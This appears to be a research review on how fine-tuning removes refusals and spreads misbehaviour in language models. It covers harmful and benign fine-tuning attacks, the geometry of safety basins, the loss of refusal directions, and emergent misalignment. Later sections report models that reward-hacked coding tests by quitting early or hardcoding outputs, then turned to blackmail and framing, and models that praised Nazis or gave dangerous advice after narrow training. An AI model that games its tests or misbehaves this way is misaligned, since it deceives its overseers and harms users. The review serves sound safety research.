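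The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including that Llama 2 is an older model. Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer, whereas Chen and colleagues added noise of the same size to every weight, which disturbs layers with small weights proportionally more. Rescoring Llama 2's exams from written answers, with the original noise, would directly test whether scoring explains the disagreement.

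Chen and colleagues do not think that right-or-wrong scoring alone creates the basin. They asked nine noisy copies of Qwen 2.5 to plan a hack of a government database, always taking the model's top-scoring word. The wording varied, but every copy refused. They take this as a sign that the basin preserves meaning, not just which words score highest. However, the margin account would also predict this result if alternative phrasings score close together while refusing scores well above complying.

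Larger models had wider basins. The smallest of six Qwen 2.5 models, with half a billion parameters, had a smooth curve that hardly resembled a basin. The 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. This agrees with what Peng and colleagues saw in the two sizes of Llama 2.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer training also widens the basin. Chen and colleagues found that it widened as they pretrained a 127-million-parameter model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the opposite in models of 15 to 90 million parameters. The longer they pretrained a model, the more a fixed amount of noise raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Both results could be right, because they cover different lengths of training. Chen and colleagues stopped at about eight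 times the usual amount of text for a model of that size. Springer and colleagues' results for the 30-million-parameter model they studied most closely start near that point and extend to about 200 times the usual amount. A basin might widen early in training and become more fragile much later, but neither experiment covers the whole range.

### Why random directions miss the dangerous ones

A model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one of them. Suppose one direction leads straight to a cliff, where the model abruptly loses a trained behaviour. By a formula that Peng and colleagues cite, a random step typically moves the model towards the cliff by only about 1/100,000 of the step's length. A random test can therefore miss a cliff that is very close.

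Chen and colleagues looked for such cliffs by searching for the direction that did the most damage, using steps of the same size as their random ones. In every model, and for every skill, performance had collapsed at the smallest distance they tested. (That distance was evidently too large to show the shape of the collapse.)

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes, and the training data made a large difference. Chen and colleagues compared three such directions for Qwen 2.5. Moving the weights towards the developers' own long-context version had much the same effect as random noise. The direction from training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, had a narrower basin with steeper sides. The effect was most uneven along the direction from ten training steps on harmful AdvBench examples, where safety collapsed quickly while maths, coding and general knowledge held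 up.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, looked for an unusually safe direction by subtracting the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version. They called the difference the alignment direction. Llama 2 stayed safe under a change of 0.129 along this direction, but only 0.010 along a direction produced by harmful fine-tuning. The figures were 0.659 and 0.015 for Qwen 2, and 0.307 and 0.005 for Gemma 2. The safe region, which they call a "narrow safety basin", therefore extends 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one.

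They also used this to protect models during fine-tuning by adding a penalty for movement away from the alignment direction. In their standard test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the penalty cut the share of unsafe replies from Llama 2 from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the task. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not help. These results are better evidence than the measured distances alone because they show that changing the direction of training changes the outcome.

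Movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is not always harmful, so Yang and colleagues are too broad in describing it as dangerous in general. Random directions are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a measured overlap of less than 1%, and models tolerate a good deal of random noise. The perpendicular space contains the harmful directions along with a vast number of harmless ones. The penalty Yang and colleagues use restricts movement in both, and it works because harmful training moves the weights through that space.

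### What the size of a basin can guarantee

Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how much any fine-tuning can damage a model, whatever its data or direction. The limit applies to a noisy version of the model, which adds fresh random noise to its weights before answering. Let σ be the scale of the noise, p the noisy model's average score before fine-tuning, and D the total distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Then

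average score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the previous section and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof works because averaging over noise smooths out cliffs. Before and after fine-tuning, the noisy model draws its weights from two clouds whose centres are D apart. If D is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that their average scores cannot differ greatly.

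The result requires a score between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of the same scale σ on every weight. It does not require the original model to be smooth. A wider basin allows a stronger guarantee because p stays high at a larger σ.

With p = 0.9, the score is guaranteed to be at least 61% after fine-tuning that moves the weights by σ, and at least 24% after a move of 2σ. Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 for the safety of Qwen 2.5, but their own harmful fine-tuning moved its weights by 0.071, or about 24σ, where the guaranteed score is practically zero. An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead, which would raise the guarantee only to about 14%. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

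The guarantee is so weak because it has to cover the worst direction. Noise of scale 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights adds up to a distance of about 251, which Chen and colleagues take as the radius of the basin. They can guarantee safety in any direction only up to about 0.01. The harmful fine-tuning moved the weights by less than 1/3,000 of the basin's radius, and training on Alpaca moved them by 3.14 at most. Staying within the radius is therefore no evidence that a fine-tuned model is still safe.

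Chen and colleagues also make a more practical argument, that benign fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise of the same size because it is meant to improve the model. Their Alpaca result limits this argument, since the basin was narrower in the Alpaca direction than in random directions. By "benign" they mean training on data similar to the original, which excludes much of the fine-tuning that operators do.

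Still, tolerance of noise and tolerance of fine-tuning seem to be related. Chen and colleagues pretrained one small model normally and another with noise added to its weights at every step, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. The average error on text like the pretraining data rose by 0.55 in the normal model and by 0.40 in the one trained with noise. The experiment measured text prediction in a 127-million-parameter model, so the same benefit has yet to be shown for refusal in a large model.

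## Further fine-tuning and the loss of refusal and skills

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the smallest number Peng and colleagues tried, removed most refusals. Finding out whether refusals disappear gradually or abruptly requires testing the model every training step or two.

### The first six steps

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested that often in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, with 64 examples in each gradient step (one update of the weights). GPT-4 then judged the model's replies to 330 harmful requests.

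| Gradient steps | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The full fine-tuning runs on harmful examples ended at 88.9%, so six steps caused nearly all of the loss. Linear interpolation between the test results puts 10% of the loss at about 0.8 steps and 90% at about 4.7, a transition width of roughly four steps.

In a run of several hundred steps, this loss looks abrupt and comes at the very start, so an operator testing every 100 steps would see only the end result. Across the six steps, the loss is gradual. Refusal had already weakened by the second step, which left almost no time for a warning before the decline began.

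Some harmless data may work as quickly. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), by He, Xia and Henderson, for a sharp fall in refusal within five steps of training on ordinary instructions. They give no step-by-step figures for it. (This Springer is not the one who studied overtrained models.)

Qi and colleagues explain the rapid loss of refusal by noting that fine-tuning makes its largest changes where the model's predictions differ most from the training examples. A safety-trained model gives very low probability to the opening words of a harmful answer, so the early steps mostly change its predictions for those words. Later in the answer, its predictions are already close to those of a model without safety training.

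They tested this by adding a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, much stronger for the first five word fragments of a reply than for the rest. After training on harmful examples, attack success was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Llama 2 still learned three harmless tasks nearly as well with the penalty, scoring 1.6 points lower on dialogue summaries, 0.6 on database queries and 4.3 on maths. This is good evidence for the explanation, because protecting the opening largely prevented the loss of refusal. It also supports treating a refusal as one early decision with one margin.

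### How much damage harmless data does

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, the source of the earlier results on restoring refusal, measured the damage from fine-tuning on 100 general instruction-and-answer pairs. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained on the pairs five times in batches of 20, for 25 gradient steps in total. They used the developers' own versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, plus two versions of each with extra safety training. The versions with extra training initially refused every harmful test request. After fine-tuning, attack success was between 59.6% and 85.7% in all six models.

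After training on 5,000 examples, or about 1,250 steps, attack success was between 57.6% and 74.8%. The loss of refusal had therefore ended by the first test, at 25 steps, and could have happened at any point before it.

The loss was slower with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. In the developers' version of Llama, the attack success rate was 6.2% before training, 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. In Qwen, it fell from 7.3% to 4.5% and then rose to 9.1%. The same data can therefore produce an abrupt or a gradual loss, depending on the training method. LoRA may protect refusal, or it may only change the model more slowly. Comparing the two methods once each has changed the model's behaviour on the new task by the same amount would help to show which is true.

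Other harmless datasets did much less damage. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 on dialogue summaries raised the success rate of attacks from 1.5% to 23.4%, but fine-tuning on maths raised it only to 3.3%. For a Gemma model, the rate never exceeded 2.9% after fine-tuning on any of the three harmless tasks. The data, models and training settings all differed from those in the routing study, so other operators can infer little from a figure like 85.7% about what to expect.

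One explanation for the damage is that a few harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that pushed least in that direction. In one version of Llama, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time with those examples and 83.0% with random ones. Selection reduced the damage, but most of it remained. A second selection method helped less, and slightly increased the damage in one model.

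Loss of refusal also depends on how the model would have responded to the training requests before fine-tuning. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied harmless requests that a model was wrongly inclined to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer requests it would have refused, which can lead it to answer harmful ones too. They compared four datasets of 100 examples that had identical answers but differed in how often the original Llama 3.1 model refused the requests.

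| Training requests refused beforehand | Harm score after 250 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The harm score is a judge's average rating of replies to 520 harmful prompts, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit harmful help. The model scored 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the unaltered requests. The score rises by degrees across the levels, though more than half of the rise comes between the first two. Each level is a different dataset, not a later point in one run, so the table does not show how refusal falls over time. Each score also comes from a single run.

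The response looked more like a threshold when Wang and colleagues varied the share of such examples in a set of 1,000, using a smaller Llama model. After 1,000 steps, attack success was 15% when these examples made up half of the set, 30% when they made up 70%, 72% at 90% and 94% at 100%. The 94% comes from phrase matching, but the same model's harm score was only 2.47, so many replies that contained no refusal phrase were evidently not very harmful.

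In some related runs, refusal fell early and then largely returned as training on the same harmless data continued. Stopping such a run early could therefore produce a less safe model than letting it finish. A content filter would not have helped much in either case, since the one Wang and colleagues ran flagged none of the examples in their main dataset.

### Drift inside the model

Earlier research found that refusal depends on a small set of directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) identified these directions in Llama 3.1 and tracked them through fine-tuning. Their alignment score measures how closely the model's activations for harmful prompts line up with the original refusal directions, where 1 is a perfect match. They also measured how far the refusal directions rotated.

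| Checkpoint | Alignment | Rotation | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

This loss is gradual. The internal score, alignment, changed slightly faster than the behaviour. By checkpoint 200, alignment had made 43% of its total fall and attack success 29% of its total rise. But attack success was already rising at the first test after training began, so alignment gave no warning before attack success began to rise. The table does not name the training data or give error ranges. The training method apparently learns small edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning may not produce the same curve.

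RefusalGuard also proposes a remedy of the same name, which penalises edits that move activations along the refusal directions. With a moderate penalty, the model finished at an alignment of 0.84 and an attack success rate of 12%, almost the same as the unprotected model at checkpoint 100 (0.85 and 11%). A weaker penalty gave 0.80 and 17%, close to the unprotected model at checkpoint 200. Similar alignment thus went with similar attack success, whether the model had trained briefly without protection or for longer with it. Alignment is therefore a more useful measure of the dose than the number of steps, at least for this model.

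The penalty also preserved most refusals when the training data was harmless. After ordinary LoRA training on maths, medical questions or general instructions, Llama 3.1 answered 35% to 37% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With RefusalGuard, it answered 3.5% to 4.8%, and its accuracy on the new task was about two percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

### A theory in which the loss starts slowly

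In the noise experiments, random steps rarely hit the directions that damage refusal. Training on school maths should be nearly random with respect to refusal, yet it can still weaken it. To explain this, Springer and colleagues propose that training starts out pointing away from the damaging directions and then curves into them.

They describe sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, F, which records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond when its weights move in each direction. Their *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

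1. Low-rank sensitivity: a small number of directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity of refusal.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning update has almost no component in those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the update turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the start, H the matrix of its second derivatives, and t the training time. Early in training, the weights have moved by approximately

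movement ≈ −t g + (t² / 2) H g

The first term describes movement in a straight line, which does almost no harm to refusal because of the second condition. The second term describes how the path bends away from that line, by a distance that grows as t², as it would under any steady acceleration.

The damage grows as the square of that distance, because Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts at the best possible point for refusal, where small movements cost almost nothing. Squaring t² gives t⁴. Leaving out the smaller terms,

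loss ≥ ½ × (γt² / 2)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the amount of training multiplies the loss by 16. The loss here is a divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the right responses have moved from their original values.

| Share of the run completed | Share of the final loss |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the loss follows t⁴ exactly, it reaches 10% of its final value after 56% of the run and 90% after 97%. Someone watching the run would see very little of the loss in the first half and about two-thirds of it in the last quarter. Springer and colleagues conclude that failures that look sudden develop smoothly.

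But the transition takes up 41% of the run, compared with less than 8% for the cliff in the invented fine-tuning example. A t⁴ curve also has no natural turning point. If the operator stops halfway and replots the results, the curve has the same shape, nearly flat in the first half and steep at the end. A real cliff would stay at the same step however long the run lasted.

Under the margin account, the same drift could produce a real cliff in refusal. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly as the square of the shift in a margin, so a divergence growing as t⁴ corresponds to margins falling as t². Suppose the margins of the earlier bunched model fall this way and their mean reaches zero at step 1,450. The transition in the refusal rate then takes about 116 steps, half as many as when the margins fall steadily. Without the bunching, the accelerating drift would not produce a cliff.

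### How well the fourth-power law fits

Springer and colleagues found that a few directions dominated the sensitivity in the models they examined, which supports the first condition. They did not test the exponent. They also calculated how much each fine-tuned model's weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions, and compared this with a harm score from 1 to 5. For full fine-tuning, the overlap separated all but one of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harm.

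They also say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their results include two exceptions. Llama models trained with LoRA on dialogue summaries and on maths both scored 1.10, down from 1.11 before fine-tuning.

The derivation also has a gap. The formula for the damage includes an error term that grows as the cube of the total distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to t from the first step. The error is therefore of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. A more careful proof might still give a t⁴ bound, because a divergence cannot be negative and this restricts the cubic term. But the two theorems as stated do not establish that bound, and they apply only to an early stretch of training of unknown length.

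The measured curves also don't look like t⁴. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the rise in attack success grew from 20.9 points at step 2 to 74.9 at step 4, a factor of 3.6, whereas a t⁴ law would give a factor of 16. However, this isn't a fair test, because the training data were harmful. When the first updates already affect refusal directly, the theory predicts growth as t², or a factor of 4. The close match is probably luck, since an attack success rate is not a divergence and cannot exceed 100%.

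The RefusalGuard curve is harder to reconcile with the theory. Under a t⁴ law, only 0.01% of the total rise in attack success would have occurred by checkpoint 100, but the actual figure was 12%. The drift in alignment was also fastest at the start, when it should be slowest under the theory. By checkpoint 100, 21% of the total drift had occurred, compared with the 1% expected if drift grew as t² and 10% if it grew linearly. If this run used a different kind of training from the one in the theory, that could explain some of the mismatch.

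A slow start also fits poorly with a loss that takes five steps. The slow first half would last only two or three steps, too few for a theory of smooth, continuous training to describe well. The five-step result does not refute the theory, because the theory can fit any speed if γ is large enough, but it cannot predict the speed without a value for γ. Springer and colleagues suggest that operators estimate γ before training, but they also say that the necessary curvature calculations take a prohibitive amount of computation.

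It is still plausible that training can turn towards the sensitive directions. Some defences identify these directions once, before training, and block movement along them. If the updates and the sensitive directions both change during training, operators would have to recalculate the directions as the run goes on.

### Knowledge and skills

Long before anyone trained a neural network to refuse requests, researchers knew that networks could lose what they had learned. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. Learning the second set of sums severely disrupted the network's performance on the first. They called this catastrophic interference, now better known as catastrophic forgetting.

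Large language models forget less dramatically under the training developers now use. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after nearly 30 training runs, using 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it also brought sizeable gains in maths. Larger models generally forgot less.

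They counted forgetting question by question, because losses and gains can cancel out in an average, as they did in the rounded reward model. Some changes are only lucky guesses that later turn out wrong, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the number expected by chance. For questions with k options,

forgetting by chance = (share wrong before / (k − 1)) × share wrong after

The first factor estimates how many correct answers were guesses. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%. If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong, about 8% would count as forgotten. (The paper gives about 6% for a similar example, which does not seem to follow from its own formula.)

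These are comparisons of two points, so they cannot show whether knowledge fades or collapses. The routing study has a third point and tested refusal in the same models. These are its results for full fine-tuning of the developers' versions, with knowledge measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%:

| Harmless examples | Llama attack success | Llama knowledge | Qwen attack success | Qwen knowledge |
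| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |

Both models lost refusal faster than skills. When refusal stopped falling, Llama had lost a third of the points it would eventually lose on the exam, and Qwen had lost a fifth. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of skills as mild by comparison. This fits Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama had already lost nearly 14 points by then, and after 5,000 examples its score was close to chance. With LoRA, both models stayed within four points of their original scores throughout.

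The study also compared refusal with skills that the models had recently learned. It first trained them on science questions and news articles, and then on the 100 general examples. The comparison is weak in three of the four cases, because the first round of training changed the score by less than three points and so left little new skill to lose. In the fourth, Qwen's score on news articles rose by 7.3 points and then fell by only 1.5. This single case suggests that refusal is more fragile than some recently learned skills.

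A lower score does not always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialized for programming that could answer a question about a US president but then continued into code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. They also cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who traced most of the decline they measured to a weaker ability to follow instructions. Losses like these are called *spurious forgetting*, in which performance on an old task drops early in training on a new one but recovers with a little retraining.

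### Erased or only disconnected

In the routing study, Guo and colleagues make a similar argument about refusal. They think that a model learns to recognize harmful requests in pretraining and that safety training mainly connects this recognition to refusal. On their account, harmless fine-tuning disrupts the connection but leaves the recognition intact.

The paper's best evidence comes from reading the model's internal state after each layer as if the model were about to choose its first word from it. This gives a refusal margin at each layer, which is the refusal score minus the compliance score. In the safety-trained model, the margin becomes positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rises sooner and goes higher, so the average margin never becomes positive.

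The researchers then copied the safety-trained model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer restored 96.9% of the original margin, but a high figure is expected there because the last layer's state almost completely determines the next word. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means the fine-tuned model's later layers must have been undoing some of what the earlier ones supplied.

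They also found that the sensitivity of refusal in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions, and they treat this rise as the mechanism of the failure. The rise could equally be a symptom, because their measure depends on how strongly the weights would have to change to make a refusal more likely, and that tends to increase whenever a model becomes less likely to refuse.

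After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. Such quick recovery would be expected if fine-tuning had only disconnected the behaviour. But a model may also be able to learn refusal from scratch very quickly. Zhang and colleagues saw a model learn a fixed refusal in roughly 100 steps. To show that some of the original refusal training survived, researchers would need to compare how many examples it takes to restore refusal with how many it takes to teach it to a similar model without safety training. The routing study's smaller safety set had 256 examples, but that was not necessarily the minimum needed, and the model already refused most harmful requests before it saw them.

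The earlier result with an "I'm sorry" opening has the same weakness, because Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in models without safety training. When they started a pretrained Llama 2's replies with various refusal phrases, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%. Written text that begins with a refusal commonly continues as one, so the opening may work even without safety training.

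The layer-by-layer readings are therefore better evidence of disconnection than either kind of recovery is. They come from mid-sized models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and may not hold after 5,000, when Llama's general knowledge had also collapsed.

A repaired model also needs a second test, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Wang and colleagues produced two models that refused too much by accident, in a control experiment that used refusals as the training answers. Neither answered any of the harmful requests. One also refused all 200 ordinary requests, and the other refused 66.5% of them, compared with 3% before training. Guo and colleagues checked their repaired models mainly with multiple-choice exams, which might not reveal this problem. An operator who repairs a model with a few safety examples should also test it on ordinary open-ended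 requests before putting it back into use.

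## Narrow harmful training and the disputed sudden turn to broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can spread bad behaviour as well as remove good behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

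Broad misbehaviour after narrow training differs from a loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong effect. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but handled harmful questions much as before. An operator who tracks only the refusal rate could miss the problem.

Researchers disagree about how suddenly narrow harmful training leads to broad misbehaviour. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models switch from aligned to misaligned in a short window of training, and that the switch is detectable in the weights. Rao and colleagues tested both claims by repeatedly misaligning and realigning a model.

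### Repeated training on bad and good advice

Researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Other runs started with the safe answers, switched to the risky ones, and then switched back. Each phase lasted about 700 steps. All the runs used LoRA, either with the smallest possible adapter or with larger adapters throughout the model.

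About every 25 steps, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and separately for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

In the bad-good-bad runs, misaligned answers rose sharply in the first phase, then fell away within the first 40 good examples, or about five steps. The second bad phase had little effect, as if the good advice had made the model resistant.

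The apparent immunity came from the length of the answers. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They do not explain why length matters. One possibility is that longer answers give the model more text to learn from, so the same number of good examples amounted to more training.

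Rao and colleagues say in their abstract that rapid realignment itself largely disappeared after the correction. However, they still report realignment in the corrected runs, so their results support only the narrower conclusion that the lasting protection disappeared.

The experiment covers one model family and mainly one dataset, and other work suggests that the dataset matters a lot. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which also used Qwen2.5, reports misalignment rates of 21.7% after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after dangerous sports advice. Insecure code had almost no effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing only the format of the data, by recasting advice as code or code as advice, significantly reduced misalignment. This supports Rao and colleagues' broader point that surface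 features of the data can drive the result.

### The supposed marks in the weights

The first proposed sign of a sudden turn is a spike in the gradient, which measures how strongly each batch of examples pushes on the weights. Rao and colleagues found no clear spike except one near step 200, which they consider spurious.

The second is a sudden turn in the path that the weights take during training. If v(t) is the add-on's weights at step t, the measure is

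turn at step t = cos(v(t + 5) − v(t), v(t − 5) − v(t))

This is the cosine of the angle between the path ahead and the path behind. It is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the two directions are then opposite, and +1 if the weights double back.

The measure spiked near step 200 of the first bad phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Neither of the next two phases had a similar spike. The measure fluctuated throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse.

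An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the sudden turn as a warning. The evidence against the original finding is weaker, because it compares results from two different set-ups. The spike comes from the smallest add-on, while the behaviour curve that Rao and colleagues cite beside it comes from the larger ones.

Other internal signs may also depend on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested two copies of an OLMo model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Researchers found a direction associated with misalignment in the insecure-code copy's activations, then removed that direction from the medical-advice copy. This made the medical-advice copy more misaligned, while removing its own misalignment direction made it less misaligned.

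### How a cut-off can create the jump

The cut-off at 30 could make a steady decline look sudden, much as pass-or-fail scoring does elsewhere. Suppose that the alignment scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a spread of 10 points, and that training lowers the average steadily:

| Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
| --- | --- |
| 90 | 0% |
| 70 | 0% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
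| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

The average falls by 40 points before the misalignment rate reaches even 2%. The next 40 points take the rate to 98%.

Real answers may not follow this pattern. If most are fine and a few are terrible, training might make the terrible ones more common. The average score and the share below 30 would then change together, and the cut-off would not create a jump. Plotting both would show which pattern the answers follow.

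The coherence cut-off can cause the opposite error. If further training makes a model's answers less coherent, a harmful answer that scores 45 for coherence no longer counts as misaligned. The model then appears to recover because its harmful answers are excluded for being incoherent.

### Testing every two steps

Park, Chauhan and Liu avoided cut-offs in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and maths data with three levels of misalignment, including none, and tested it every two steps. Their judge scored answers from 0 to 100 for "evil", meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate. They averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

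On the misaligned medical data, the evil score began to rise between steps 14 and 16. By step 20 it had reached 31 with mildly misaligned data and 47 with strongly misaligned data. On the maths data, it stayed below 1 throughout. The runs lasted several hundred steps, so the rise on the medical data was abrupt on the scale of a run. A cut-off cannot have caused it. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* calls the process gradual. Both descriptions are defensible, as they were for the model that lost most of its refusals in six steps of harmful fine-tuning.

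The model also began to make up facts earlier, at step 2. Park and colleagues report that these hallucinations came 18 to 22 checkpoints before the evil behaviour, but that cannot be the gap between the two onsets, because step 16 is only the eighth checkpoint. The onsets they report are 12 to 14 steps apart.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment rose gradually in most runs, roughly logarithmically as the model's error on its training data fell. This does not contradict the workshop result, because the two studies measured the training dose differently. In some runs the error dropped quickly and then levelled off, so a smooth relationship with error could look like a jump when plotted against steps. Runs with similar training error ended with similar misalignment, even when the learning rate varied differently during training.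 Training error may therefore be a better measure of the dose than the number of steps, at least for LoRA training on one dataset.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, presented by Costa and Vicente at the 2026 ICML conference, measured models only before and after training, so it does not show whether they changed gradually or abruptly. "Collapse" in the title describes how much they changed. Costa and Vicente asked four leading models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing different characters. After training on insecure code, the answers varied 55% more from one character to another, by their measure, and consistency within a character fell by 65%. Training on secure code left the first measure almost unchanged but also reduced consistency somewhat.

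### Changing the share of bad data

Dubiński and colleagues varied the dose differently, by mixing insecure code with harmless chat in different proportions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture, then asked eight innocent questions, both in the ordinary way and with an added instruction to write the answer as Python text, which resembled the format of the insecure code.

On ordinary questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and below 2.1% in GPT-4.1 for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Training on insecure code alone misaligns these models, so most of the rise must come between 90% and 100%, which looks like a threshold.

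With the coding instruction, the same models misbehaved at much lower doses:

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o had almost reached its 90% level when only a fifth of the data was bad. The same models can thus appear to have a late, abrupt change or an early, steep rise, depending on how the tester words the question.

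A smooth average over eight questions can also hide sudden changes in individual ones. Some questions drew more misaligned answers as the share of insecure code rose. Others drew almost none until the share passed a threshold, and for some the rate peaked and then fell. This last pattern held up when the researchers trained six models at each of three key proportions, so it was not just noise.

A second experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. An operator testing a fine-tuned model should therefore include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data,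 even if the model gives no misaligned answers to general questions.

The share of bad data in a training set doesn't fully measure how harmful the set is, because some bad examples do far more damage than others. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selected 5% of the harmful examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%.

### When a model learns to cheat

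A model can also learn to misbehave broadly without being trained on bad answers, if it finds ways to cheat on its training tasks and the cheating spreads. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. They rewarded the model for passing, which it could do by quitting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code.

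Broader misbehaviour rose over 24 steps as the model began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The tests of misbehaviour included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague, and a wide range of automated conversations.

Jose and Stastny also trained some copies on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable, to try to prevent broader misbehaviour. These copies expressed the intended belief when questioned, but ended up more misaligned than the copies without this preparation (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). In nearly all of their runs, the model was cheating within 10 to 15 steps. Misalignment in these copies rose with the cheating and stayed flat once the model cheated almost every time.

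This training method compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones. When every attempt cheats successfully, they all score equally well, so further training steps barely change the weights. The plateau therefore does not mean that the damage had reached a natural limit.

Broad misbehaviour clearly rose after cheating began, but the published curves cannot show whether it had a sudden jump of its own. They average several runs, and if those runs began cheating at different steps, the average would be smoother than any one of them.

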